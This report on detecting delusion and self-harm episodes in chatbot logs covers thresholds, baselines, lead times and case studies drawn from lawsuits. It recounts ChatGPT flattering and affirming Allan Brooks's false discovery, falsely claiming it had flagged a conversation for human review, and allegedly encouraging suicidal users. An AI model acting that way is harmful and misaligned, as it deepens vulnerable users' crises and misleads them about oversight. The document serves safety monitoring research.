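# Detecting short escalation episodes in long-term chatbot logs

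## What an escalation episode is

Companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude keep logs of users' conversations. An escalation episode is a short, intense period of delusion, self-harm or other crisis as it appears in one of these logs. A small number of users go through such a period, some after months of ordinary use, and the signs of it are scattered among thousands of harmless messages. Detecting an episode resembles older problems in engineering and public health, where people monitor a machine or disease counts for a change. In those fields too, an alarm has to come early enough to be useful, and people start to ignore it if it is usually wrong.

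### What a chatbot log contains

A log is a list of messages in chronological order. Each message has text, an author (the user or the chatbot), a date and time, and a label for its conversation. A conversation is one chat thread, which the user may leave and resume days or weeks later.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot use. Their logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of roughly 20,600 messages and 250 conversations per person. The median conversation had 14 messages but the mean was about 82, so a few very long conversations hold a large share of the messages. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which a user expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, about one in every 5,700 messages. Delusional thinking was far more common, appearing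 in 15.5% of user messages. A monitoring system may have to work with either rare or common signals.

Nobody can read logs of that size in full for every user, so a classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories, makes the first pass. A flag is the mark it puts on a message as a possible sign of risk. OpenAI's *Moderation* documents a free classifier that the company offers to developers. For each of thirteen categories, the classifier returns true or false, along with a confidence score between 0 and 1. One category covers speakers who express an intent to harm themselves. A broader one also covers content that only depicts self-harm, so the classifier can flag a scene in a novel as well as a confession. The documentation's example is a frame from a war film, which the classifier flags for violence with a score of 0.86.

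None of the thirteen categories covers delusion, so a system that looks for delusions needs its own classifier. Moore and colleagues made one by having a language model read each message together with the three before it and score it from 0 to 10 against a written description. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the model behind its classifier and warns that rules based on the scores may need recalibration. In a year-long log, an upgrade could change a person's count of flags even if the person has not changed.

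Sessions are a better unit of time than conversations, because a conversation may last a month and the activity from one bad evening may be spread across five of them. A session is a period of activity without a long pause, even if it spans several conversations. Researchers have to choose how long a pause must be to end a session, and their choice affects the counts.

A user's baseline is the usual level of a signal for that user. The signal can be flags per week, messages per day, or anything else a program can count. Two users with the same count this week can have very different baselines.

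### Why a check of one message at a time falls short

Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident interviewed in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, describes a colleague's patient who worries a lot about her health. She tells ChatGPT about an ache, and it sensibly answers that this sounds normal but that she should see a doctor if certain worse things happen. She sends the same prompt 20 times a day, and the repeated reassurance could make her anxiety worse. A classifier that judged each exchange on its own would correctly pass all 20.

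OpenAI acknowledges in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that a message to ChatGPT may look harmless alone even when the pattern around it does not. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a user who shows subtle signs of harmful intent in one conversation and makes a related request in another. The later request can look benign without the earlier context.

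Clinicians have made a similar complaint about chatbot testing. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, report that a minority of users seem to drift into delusions or suicidal crises over days or weeks, and that harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges. Most safety tests grade a single reply, and the newer ones tend to stop at five turns. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) sorted simulated chats into four groups: those that stayed at low risk, those in which the chatbot's behaviour gradually worsened, those in which it turned bad early and stayed bad, and those in which it worsened and then recovered. These patterns show that one reply is a poor sample of a conversation, but they describe the chatbot's behaviour from turn to turn, so they don't indicate how long a real person's crisis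 lasts.

In the position paper *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) at Google and Cornell University argue that safety work has concentrated on risks visible at one point in time and neglected those that build up over continued use. They give the example of a user who refers to depressive thoughts ten times. The user may just be curious if all ten references fall within one conversation, but references spread over ten weekly sessions may point to a more serious and lasting problem. Both cases contain about the same amount of text, so a language model that estimates elapsed time from the amount of text may fail to tell them apart.

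The example is an illustration not based on data, and it covers only the case where spread-out signals are the worrying ones. Ten references in a single night, from someone who had never raised the subject in a year of use, could also be the start of an acute crisis. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what is usual for that person, as well as the number and spacing of the references.

### The definition

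An escalation episode is a bounded period in which risk signals run well above the user's own baseline, with an onset, a peak and an end. To make this exact, let x(t) be the number of flags on day t, let b be the baseline in flags per day, taken from an earlier and quieter stretch of the log, and let d be a margin that the operator of the system chooses. An episode is then a run of days from s to e on which

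x(t) ≥ b + d

while the days just before s and just after e fall below that line. Day s is the onset, day e is the end, and the peak is the day with the largest x(t). Taken literally, the rule would split an episode in two whenever the user had one quiet day, so a working system has to tolerate short gaps. It also has to settle on d, and a small d finds more episodes at the price of more false alarms.

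Several other patterns can look like an episode:

- In a slow drift the signal climbs a little at a time, and no day stands out as the onset. If the system recalculates the baseline from recent weeks, the baseline climbs too and conceals the rise.
- A lasting change of level has an onset but no end. Someone with a long-term depression might begin to talk about it with a chatbot every week, and after a few months the higher count is simply that person's new baseline.
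- Heavy but harmless use raises the number of messages and leaves the risk flags where they were.
- A single disclosure is one message, perhaps a plain statement that the user has thought about suicide, with nothing similar around it. It may deserve a response at once, and a check of single messages is the right tool for it.

The definition applies to the log, and Morrin and colleagues warn that nobody can reliably infer a mental state from a transcript. Two users may write nearly the same words in very different states, and the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. An episode in the log is therefore a reason to look more closely, but a log without one is only weak evidence that the user is well.

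### Why "AI-associated delusion" and not "AI psychosis"

Some episodes consist of delusional talk, which the press usually calls "AI psychosis". Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) points out that the phrase covers several different phenomena and is not a formal diagnosis. One objection to the phrase is that psychosis is a wider condition, in which delusions occur together with hallucinations, disorganised thought and trouble in daily functioning. A chat log may contain evidence of a delusion, a false belief held firmly against contrary evidence, but it can seldom establish the rest. Moore and colleagues chose the term "AI delusions" because it names a symptom without implying a diagnosis.

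The other objection to the term "AI psychosis" is that it implies the chatbot caused the illness. Sarma dislikes the term for this reason, since heavy chatbot use may itself be a symptom. In the UCSF Magazine interview, Sarma compares it to a patient's frequent showers during manic episodes, which are an early sign of the mania but don't cause it. A change in chatbot use could therefore give useful warning even when the chatbot did not contribute to the illness.

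Clinical records also suggest that chatbots more often worsen existing symptoms than trigger new ones. Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and classified 28 as having psychosis linked with chatbot use. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of the 28, was the object of the delusion in 21%, and had rarely set off new symptoms. These percentages are rough because the study comes from one hospital and used a rating system without clinical validation.

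*Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) uses "AI psychosis" as a descriptive label and explicitly makes no causal claim. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) uses "AI-associated delusions" only for false beliefs that the user and chatbot build up together. For monitoring, it is more practical to define an AI-associated delusion more loosely, as a delusional belief that developed or grew during chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot caused it.

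### Online detection, delay and lead time

Offline detection uses the whole log, while online detection uses only the data up to the present moment. Mitchell and colleagues hope for online detection, which they contrast with "post-hoc" detection. An analyst who works offline can see where an episode ended, but an online system has to classify the signal while it is still rising, when an episode, a slow drift and a lasting change of level may all look alike.

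Two intervals measure how well an online system performed. The detection delay is the time from the onset of the episode to the alarm. The lead time is the time from the alarm to the harm it was meant to prevent. If an episode begins on 1 March, the alarm comes on 5 March and the harm occurs on 12 March, the detection delay is four days and the lead time is seven. The two add up to the time from onset to harm, so each extra day of delay shortens the lead time by a day. An alarm that comes after the harm has a negative lead time.

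### Four invented logs and a fixed threshold

The simplest detector counts each user's flags every week and raises an alarm when the count reaches a threshold, which is fixed and the same for every user. Four invented logs show how this rule behaves with a threshold of 10.

| Log | What happens | Flags | Alarm at 10 flags a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A deadline week with 300 messages a day | None | Never, and there is nothing to miss |
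| B | Signs of risk grow over twelve weeks | 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21 | From week 9 |
| C | Months of calm, then two bad days | 2 or 3 a week, then 6 a day for two days | Only once the system counts the whole week |
| D | A novelist works on a dark book | 15 every week | Every week |

The rule passes over Log A only because it counts flags. The user in Log A sends 2,100 messages in the deadline week, so a rule based on message volume would probably have picked out this log first.

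For log B, the alarm is correct but late. The first four weeks average 2.5 flags, and an analyst looking back would probably place the start of the rise in week 5. By the start of week 9, the user has already collected 35 flags. Some of the delay is reasonable, because the 4 flags in week 5 could easily have been chance. The 7 flags in week 7 are less likely to be chance, but they don't trigger the alarm either. The log stops at its highest count, so nobody can yet tell whether it records an episode or a drift with no end.

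Log C fits the definition of an episode best. A daily count never gets near 10, and the result of a weekly count depends on which days of the week the episode falls on. If the two bad days are a Tuesday and a Wednesday and the system adds up the week on Sunday night, the total is at least 12 and the alarm sounds more than five days after the onset. If the harm came on Wednesday night, the lead time is minus four days. If the bad days are instead a Sunday and the following Monday, each calendar week contains 6 flags from the crisis and at most 3 ordinary ones, so the total is at most 9 and no alarm sounds. A rolling count of the past seven days, updated with every message, would fix this particular fault and reach 10 during the second day.

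The novelist in log D sets off an alarm every week, or 52 a year. Reviewers would soon learn to ignore them, which is dangerous because if the novelist went through the same two days as the user of log C, the weekly count would rise to about 27 but the alarm would look the same as in any other week.

No fixed weekly threshold can detect the crisis in log C without also raising an alarm on log D, the novelist's log. Avoiding that false alarm requires a threshold of at least 16 flags. At 16, log B would not trigger an alarm until week 11, and log C never would, because its worst week has at most 15 flags, 12 of them from the crisis.

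Comparing each user with their own baseline separates the two. The novelist's 15 flags are exactly the usual level. The user of log C normally has about 0.36 flags a day, so a day with 6 is about 17 times the baseline. In week 9, log B is at nearly five times its early baseline. But log A has a baseline of zero, so a single stray flag would be an infinite increase when measured as a ratio. The definition therefore adds a margin to the baseline instead of multiplying it.

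## How quickly AI-associated delusions develop

How often a detector should compare users with their own baseline depends on how quickly delusions develop. A weekly count is quick enough for a delusion that grows over half a year, but one that takes hold in a few days could be well advanced before the second count. Nobody has measured the usual speed. The best evidence comes from one man's chat log, which reporters and a former OpenAI researcher have studied, and from two collections of reports and logs from people who link chatbots to psychological harm.

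### The Brooks case

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter living near Toronto, came to believe in May 2025 that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. He had no history of mental illness. Brooks gave The New York Times a full export of his ChatGPT conversations. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reprints the newspaper's account.

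| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before May 2025 | Brooks uses chatbots for a couple of years, for recipes, a worry about his dog's diet and advice during a divorce |
| Tuesday 6 May, afternoon | After a children's video about pi, he asks ChatGPT to explain the number. They move on to physics, and ChatGPT calls a remark of his "incredibly insightful" |
| About midnight | He asks whether he sounds delusional, and ChatGPT replies that he is "not even remotely crazy" |
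| Five days in | He gives the chatbot a name, Lawrence |
| Within the first week | He reaches the limits of the free version and starts to pay $20 a month |
| Later in May | ChatGPT claims to have cracked standard encryption. Brooks writes to security agencies to warn them, skips meals, stays up late and wakes early |
| End of May | He describes the discovery to Google's chatbot Gemini, which puts the chance that it is real near 0%. He confronts ChatGPT, which finally gives in |

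Brooks spent 300 hours talking with ChatGPT over 21 days, an average of more than 14 hours a day. In over 5,000 exchanges, he wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. He averaged roughly 240 exchanges a day and about 18 words per exchange. A detector that processed only his messages would have covered about 8% of the text.

The date of onset depends on which signal is used to mark it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, places a turning point in the first discussion, when ChatGPT's tone began to change from straightforward to flattering. Brooks changed more slowly. He was still sceptical at midnight that night, still wanted proof after he began paying for the service, and started to warn the authorities only after ChatGPT claimed success with encryption. A detector applied to the chatbot's replies might therefore have flagged the conversation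 days before one that relied on the user stating a false belief with conviction.

The 21 days ran from Tuesday 6 May to about Monday 26 May. A system that adds up each user's flags every Sunday night would have had three chances to raise an alarm, on 11, 18 and 25 May, compared with 21 for a daily check. If the weekly system required two consecutive weeks with high totals, to avoid reacting to random variation, the earliest alarm would have come on 18 May, 12 days after the onset.

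Clinicians disagree about whether Brooks was delusional. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. The therapist Brooks began to see in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Brooks had asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, an average of more than two a day, and he gave up the belief soon after Gemini contradicted it. A monitoring system does not have to settle the diagnosis, but one that looked only for fixed, unquestioned beliefs might have missed him, even though his repeated requests for a reality check could themselves have been a signal.

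At the end of the episode, Gemini rejected the story when Brooks set it out in a fresh chat. But when the reporters gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and another chatbot, Claude Opus 4, short excerpts from the original conversation and had each write the next reply, both went along with the story, no matter which part of the conversation the excerpt came from. This was an informal test of 2025 models, but it suggests that a model used for monitoring should be given a summary of the log to judge, rather than asked to continue the conversation.

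### The signals OpenAI had at the time

Steven Adler, who worked at OpenAI for four years, partly on safety, analysed the transcript with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that OpenAI's own safety tools, which are classifiers that look for flattery and similar behaviour in the chatbot's replies, repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* (Landymore) reports that they flag more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming the user's "uniqueness".

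OpenAI had developed the classifiers for its research with MIT, described in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* had covered the results by late March 2025, about six weeks before Brooks asked about pi, so OpenAI could probably have computed these rates during the episode. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Adler as saying that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress.

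The percentages are totals for the whole transcript, so they don't establish that an alarm would have come early. That depends on when the rate rose. A jump from 20% to 90% on the evening of 6 May would have been easy to find, but there would have been no rise to detect if ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks just as readily about recipes. A useful alarm also has to distinguish him from other users. In April OpenAI had withdrawn an update because it made ChatGPT too flattering, so high rates may have been common that spring.

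Time spent on the product is a simpler signal because it needs no classifier. An average of 14 hours a day is extreme for almost anyone, and it would have been far above the baseline of a user who had mostly asked about dinner. The size of the increase is uncertain because the newspaper's published figures begin on 6 May. Hours alone would also flag the deadline week in log A, so they are more useful combined with the classifiers.

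After his delusion ended, Brooks demanded that ChatGPT report itself, and it replied that it had marked the conversation for human review. ChatGPT cannot do this, nor can it see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. Brooks then gave OpenAI one more signal by writing to its support team about the psychological harm. The first personal reply explained how to change the name that ChatGPT used for him. Such reports come too late to help the person who writes them, but they could give a company dated examples for testing a detector if its staff recognised them.

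### Faster and slower cases

Some cases developed about as fast as Brooks's. Nolan recounts the death of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old who had bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder. In April 2025 Taylor reportedly began to believe that he had found a conscious entity inside OpenAI's software, and later that the company had murdered it. On 25 April he told ChatGPT that he planned violence, and he died the same day in a confrontation with police. ChatGPT's safety filters responded to him only on that last day. If the reported month is right, he died within 25 days of forming the new belief.

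Michael Lines sued OpenAI in July 2026 over an episode that allegedly took weeks. Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) describes his allegation that ChatGPT drew him into a religious mania that nearly killed him. He logged back in within days of waking up in hospital, and he alleges that the chatbot then tried to lead him back into the same state. If so, the gap in his log reflected a hospital stay rather than recovery. A system that closed the episode after a few days without messages would have treated his return as a separate episode.

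Other episodes last much longer. CBS News interviewed a man named Nicholls, who came to believe, after hours of conversation, that he had discovered a new method of training AI. He spent the next six months putting time and money into a therapy chatbot and withdrawing from his family. He often sat at the computer until 2 a.m. and got up again at 6. His belief seems to have developed much faster than its consequences. A weekly count would have had about 26 chances to detect this episode, but it would have needed a baseline from before the six months.

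A long period of ordinary use often precedes a delusion. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reports that researchers saw practical use progress to a consuming fixation in some cases. Help with everyday tasks built trust, and users then moved on to personal or philosophical questions. Brooks fits this pattern, since he said his trust in ChatGPT had grown over the years before May. Trust and delusions may therefore develop at very different speeds. Trust is a poor trigger for an alarm, because most people who come to trust a chatbot presumably never develop a delusion.

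Clinical records could in principle date the onset of a delusion independently of the chat log. Moore and colleagues cite a 2025 case report by Joseph Pierre and colleagues on one patient with new-onset psychosis, and a review of psychiatrists' notes by Sidse Godske Olsen and colleagues that found 38 patients for whom chatbot use may have been harmful. Neither team analysed the patients' transcripts, so their work cannot show how much earlier the first signs appear in a log than in a clinic.

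### What 185 reports can and cannot date

The largest collection of dates comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who link chatbots to psychological harm. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports submitted through the group's website between August 2025 and February 2026. Affected users wrote 95, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. Clinically experienced raters found clear descriptions of delusional beliefs in 102 of the reports.

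Two of the medians look as though they might give the speed:

- The median length of chatbot use was 12 months, among the 64 reports that stated it. The middle half of the answers ran from 5 to 24 months.
- The median length of symptoms was 4 months, among 84 reports. The middle half ran from 1.5 to 9 months.

The researchers take the 12 months to suggest that risk may emerge over sustained use. That may be true, but the figure measures how long people had used a chatbot, not how long their delusions took to develop. If one person used a chatbot without trouble for 51 weeks and became delusional in the 52nd, and another gradually became delusional from the second month onwards, both would answer "12 months". Brooks would have answered about two years, although only eight hours passed between his question about pi and his first question about whether he sounded delusional.

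The two medians come from different sets of reports, and the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference, so subtracting one from the other does not show that people used a chatbot for eight months before they fell ill. The true median symptom length is probably longer than the reported one, because symptoms were still going on in 30 of the 185 reports and any durations given in those reports were incomplete.

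In a quarter of the reports, symptoms lasted 1.5 months or less. Brooks's three weeks are shorter than that, so he was probably among the quicker cases. Symptoms may begin before someone starts using the chatbot or continue after they stop, so four months of symptoms need not produce four months of flags.

Of the 185 reports, 86 gave the month and year the harm began, and most of these dates fell in the second and third quarters of 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that more people were using chatbots by then. They also note that in April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its model GPT-4o excessively sycophantic (too ready to agree and flatter). The survey's timing may have exaggerated the peak, because the form opened in August 2025 and closed in early February 2026, so people who fell ill that winter had little time to recognise the problem and report it.

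A cluster of onsets shows when people fell ill, but not how quickly each of them did. Dates recorded only by month are too coarse to show this, since Brooks's whole episode would fit within "May 2025". Clustering also complicates detection, because if a model update affects many users in the same weeks, a company that compares each user only with other current users could miss the shared change.

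### What the 19 logs add

Logs avoid the problem of remembered dates, and the 19 that Moore and colleagues studied are the closest thing to a sample of them. The longest conversation in them ran to 5,067 messages, against a median of 14. The researchers looked for features of a message that go with long conversations. For each of their 28 codes, which are labels such as "the user expresses romantic interest", they fitted the equation

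log(R) = β₀ + β₁C + β₂F + ε

where R is the number of messages still to come in the conversation, C is 1 if the message carries the code and 0 if it doesn't, F is the fraction of the conversation already past, and ε is the error. The quantity exp(β₁) is then the ratio between the remaining lengths with and without the code. If β₁ is 0.7, for example, the ratio is about 2.

The ratio was above 2 for romantic interest from either the user or the chatbot, and above 1.5 for messages in which the chatbot implied that it was sentient. Claims that the user's ideas had grand significance were also associated with longer conversations.

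These results show that romantic messages occur in long conversations. The equation holds a message's position F fixed, so a larger R means that the whole conversation is longer. For example, a message halfway through a conversation of 100 messages has 50 still to come, and a message halfway through one of 200 has 100. Romance may keep people talking, or long conversations may turn romantic, and Moore and colleagues accept that either is possible. The results are not a forecast of how much longer a conversation will last, and an online system would not know F anyway, because it cannot know when the conversation will end.

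The equation also counts messages rather than time, and a hundred messages could take an evening or a month. For 11 of the 19 users, the appendix gives the number of days between the first and last dated message, which ranges from 346 to 1,006, with a median of 583. These figures show how long a period the logs cover, but the appendix gives no dates of onset. One user exchanged 17,952 messages in 1,006 days, an average of 18 a day, which fits steady use and two quiet years followed by a few months of heavy use equally well.

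One other column in the appendix gives a hint about timing. It records where each user's longest conversation falls in the sequence of all their conversations, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among the 14 users who supplied more than one conversation, the position varies from 0.015 to 0.84. The longest conversation therefore has no typical place, and a detector can't assume that intensity builds steadily towards the end of a log. The exports for those 11 users contain the time of each message, so someone with access to them could plot the codes day by day. (Ashish Mehta and colleagues have fitted a statistical model to the same logs, but to ask whether the user or the chatbot drives the delusion.)

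Moore and colleagues also report that many participants went through repeated crises while messaging the chatbot. Three of the 19 had at least five messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, but the totals don't show whether those messages were spread over weeks or sent in one night. When crises recur, a system has to keep monitoring after the first alarm. It should also exclude the first crisis from the user's baseline, because otherwise the second would have to be worse than the first to stand out.

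### From these cases to a typical course

The known cases are not fully independent, because publicity about one leads to the discovery of others. Reporters found Brooks through a comment he had posted on Reddit. A man called James, whom Michigan Public (2026) interviewed, read their article while he was still convinced that he had to rescue his chatbot, and recognised his own situation in it. He contacted a support group that Brooks had helped to found, and both men now moderate it. Nicholls learned of Brooks from a television report. The Human Line Project supplied all 185 reports and some of the 19 logs, and Moore and colleagues thank Brooks for helping to connect them with participants. Some people may well appear in more than one source. People whose experience resembled the Brooks story were more likely to recognise it as an episode, while a slow drift without any grand discovery is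 easier to overlook.

People probably remember the onset as later than it was. Reports by relatives and others mentioned a loss of insight 38 percentage points more often than reports by the users themselves. A person who has lost insight can't reliably say when it happened, and a relative notices only once behaviour at home has changed. Lines needed six months before he was ready to read his own logs. If engineers tested a detector against such late dates, its detection delay would look shorter than it was.

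Logs are more reliable but also have gaps. Five of the 19 users supplied only one conversation, which leaves no earlier period from which to calculate a baseline. ChatGPT also stores a new branch whenever a user edits a message or asks for another answer, and the researchers kept only one branch of each conversation. Someone who regenerated a reply ten times in search of reassurance would appear to have asked once. People also use several products. The message that did most to end Brooks's episode is in his Gemini history, which OpenAI could not have seen.

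The lack of a comparison group is harder to fix. Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no evidence of delusion, and they warn that their codes also fit harmless conversations. Some people surely spent that May absorbed in amateur mathematics with ChatGPT, accepted a lot of flattery, and then went back to normal life. Without their logs, nobody can tell whether Brooks's first evening was unusual or whether thousands of people had one like it. The cases show how fast an episode can develop, but they can't be used to estimate how often conversations that begin the same way end without delusion.

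A more basic objection is that the delusion would have developed anyway. People develop delusions without chatbots, and someone who is already becoming manic may talk to whatever responds, including a chatbot. Raters found a previous mental illness in about a third of the 185 reports, and in more than half of those that users wrote themselves. Brooks used cannabis throughout, which Vasan considers significant because it can cause psychosis, although Brooks had smoked it for decades without trouble. But he had no history of mental illness, the content of his belief grew out of ChatGPT's replies, and the belief collapsed when another chatbot disagreed. He therefore seems more likely to have been misled than ill, but a single case can't rule out illness.

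The objection that a delusion would have come anyway matters less for detection than it does in court, because the delusion still appears in the log on some day, and an alarm on that day could still help. The objection does affect how well the timelines from 2025 will apply to later years. Future episodes should take about as long as past ones if illness sets the pace, but if the chatbot's agreement sets it, the pace will depend on the model. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats in which Moore and colleagues could identify the model.

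Newer models differ widely in how readily they agree with delusions. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) built 30 simulated users from 40 case reports and had them talk to six models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies, while three smaller models with downloadable weights did so in 53% to 61%. The simulations cannot show how fast a real delusion develops, because the researchers had every simulated user go from calm to crisis in 16 turns. But the differences between models make it doubtful that one time scale will fit every chatbot. A company that replaces its model should expect to recheck how quickly episodes develop.

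## How quickly self-harm crises develop

Families who sue OpenAI over a suicide often have the chat log, so their filings can date a crisis closely, sometimes to the minute. But these accounts are allegations from one side of a case. Clinical researchers have measured how quickly suicidal crises develop by questioning people at risk several times a day and by asking people who survived an attempt how long they took to act.

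### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Courthouse News' *'Suicide coach'* (2025) describes the case as the first known wrongful-death suit against the company. The *First Amended Complaint* by the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, describes how his ChatGPT use developed.

| When | Alleged use | Alleged signs of risk |
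|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Regular help with schoolwork | None |
| Late autumn 2024 | Hobbies, then personal talk | Loneliness, and a lack of feeling after two bereavements |
| December 2024 | Not stated | Says that the option of suicide calms him; 2 or 3 flagged messages a week |
| January 2025 | A few dozen chats a day | Discusses suicide methods |
| March 2025 | 3.7 hours a day on average | Says on 10 March that he often thinks of suicide; attempts on 22, 24 and 27 March |
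| April 2025 | More than 300 chats a day | More than 20 flagged messages a week; a fourth attempt on 4 April |

The lawyers count 377 messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes the same figures from the original complaint, so press coverage like this does not independently confirm them.

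The choice of cut-off would have greatly affected how many flags a system had to work with. About 19 weeks passed between the start of December and Raine's death. If nearly all the flags fell in those weeks, a cut-off of 90% would have left little more than one flag a week, while a cut-off of 50% would have left nine or ten. The 23 highest scores would be a strong signal if most of them fell in the last three weeks but a weak one if they were spread evenly, and the complaint doesn't give their dates.

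The published figures also leave the shape of the rise open. A straight line from 2.5 flags a week to 20 over 19 weeks gives a total of

19 × (2.5 + 20) / 2 ≈ 214

which is about 160 short of 377. Some of the missing flags may date from the autumn, but the weekly count probably also ran well above the line at some point.

On that straight line, the fixed threshold of 10 flags a week used for the four invented logs would have raised an alarm in late January, about eight weeks before the first alleged attempt. But Edelson PC alleges that Raine's use increased sharply only after 12 February, when OpenAI loosened its rules on self-harm. If the count stayed at 2.5 flags a week until that day and then climbed steadily to 20, the alarm would have come around 9 March, 13 days before the first attempt. Either way, the rise would have been slow enough to leave time to act. Both lead times are measured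 to the first attempt because the attempts were also harms to prevent. Measuring to his death would add 20 days to each and overstate the detector's performance.

A detector that tracked only the percentage of flagged messages could have missed the rise entirely. If "a few dozen" chats a day means about 36 messages, then 2.5 flags a week is about 1% of the total, and so is 20 flags a week at 300 messages a day. The comparison is rough because it sets December's flags against January's chats, but it shows how a percentage can hide rising risk when use is also growing.

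Hours before his death, Raine uploaded a last photograph, which was related to his plan. The lawyers allege that OpenAI's classifier gave it a self-harm score of 0%, although the company's image recognition had correctly identified injuries in earlier photographs. A picture, like a single message, can look harmless out of context, so one low score should not override hundreds of earlier flags.

He had said he meant to die on 1 August, but he died 16 weeks before that date. A system that delayed acting because the date was distant would have acted too late.

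Dates can be wrong even when the log is available. The complaint's introduction dates one exchange about his parents to five days before his death, but its detailed account dates the same exchange to the early hours of 10 April, the day before he died. A four-day difference has little effect on a trend over months, but it determines whether a message belongs to the final crisis.

### OpenAI's reply and the state of the case

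OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause it. It said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint used "selective portions" of the chats that needed more context.

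The two sides partly agree about Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts. The complaint itself quotes a message in which he writes that he has been suicidal since he was about 11. The rise in flags therefore measures what he told ChatGPT rather than how he felt. Some of the rise may reflect growing trust in the chatbot, as he revealed long-held thoughts for the first time. That possibility weakens the claim that ChatGPT made him suicidal, but the rise can still be useful as a warning, given the attempts that followed.

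The dates of the 100 directions to seek help could serve as a second signal alongside the flags, since each direction presumably followed something that ChatGPT treated as a sign of distress. OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal. In December 2025 it reported that the family had chosen to keep only a select portion sealed, so outsiders may eventually be able to plot the directions and flags day by day.

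A San Francisco judge put the Raine suit into a coordinated group of 13 cases at the end of January 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits, and a central dispute was whether ChatGPT is a product or a service (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt it from the strict rules of product liability.

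### A crisis concentrated in one night

Raine's four alleged attempts were spread over two weeks. In the case of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate in Texas, the greatest danger came in a single conversation. The Lanier Law Firm's *Amended Complaint* (2026) dates his first ChatGPT question, about a computer science exercise, to 3 October 2023. On 2 June 2025, 20 months later, he wrote that for perhaps two months he had not gone a day without thinking of suicide. A detector that flagged that message immediately would have been about two months late by his own account, even though the delay measured from the log would have been almost zero.

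He also stopped answering his family that month, and on 17 June the police checked on him at their request. On 26 June he told ChatGPT that his decisions were starting to lock into place. On 4 July ChatGPT produced a safety message that said a human would take over. When he asked whether it could do that, it said it could not, and that the message appeared automatically when a conversation became serious. If that is true, some automatic check had detected the danger 20 days before his last evening.

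Shamblin's final conversation with ChatGPT ran from about 11:35 p.m. on 24 July to 4:11 a.m. on 25 July. During it, he said that he planned to end his life that night. The lawyers describe this message near the start of their account but don't say when he sent it, so it came at most 4 hours and 36 minutes before the conversation ended. From 3:54 a.m. he wrote repeatedly that he was about to act, and the automatic safety message appeared five times in the remaining 17 minutes. An alarm that depended on those last messages would have left almost no time for anyone to reach him.

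CNN reviewed nearly 70 pages of chats from those hours and excerpts from thousands of earlier pages, and found that the chatbot had repeatedly encouraged him. This timeline is therefore better supported than one based only on a filing.

The length of the conversation was ordinary for Shamblin, and only its content was different. It lasted four and a half hours late at night, but he wrote in July that he had been using AI apps from 11 a.m. to 3 a.m. every day, and his conversation on 2 June had already lasted almost four hours. A count of hours that restarted at midnight would also have split the conversation into 25 minutes on one day and more than four hours on the next.

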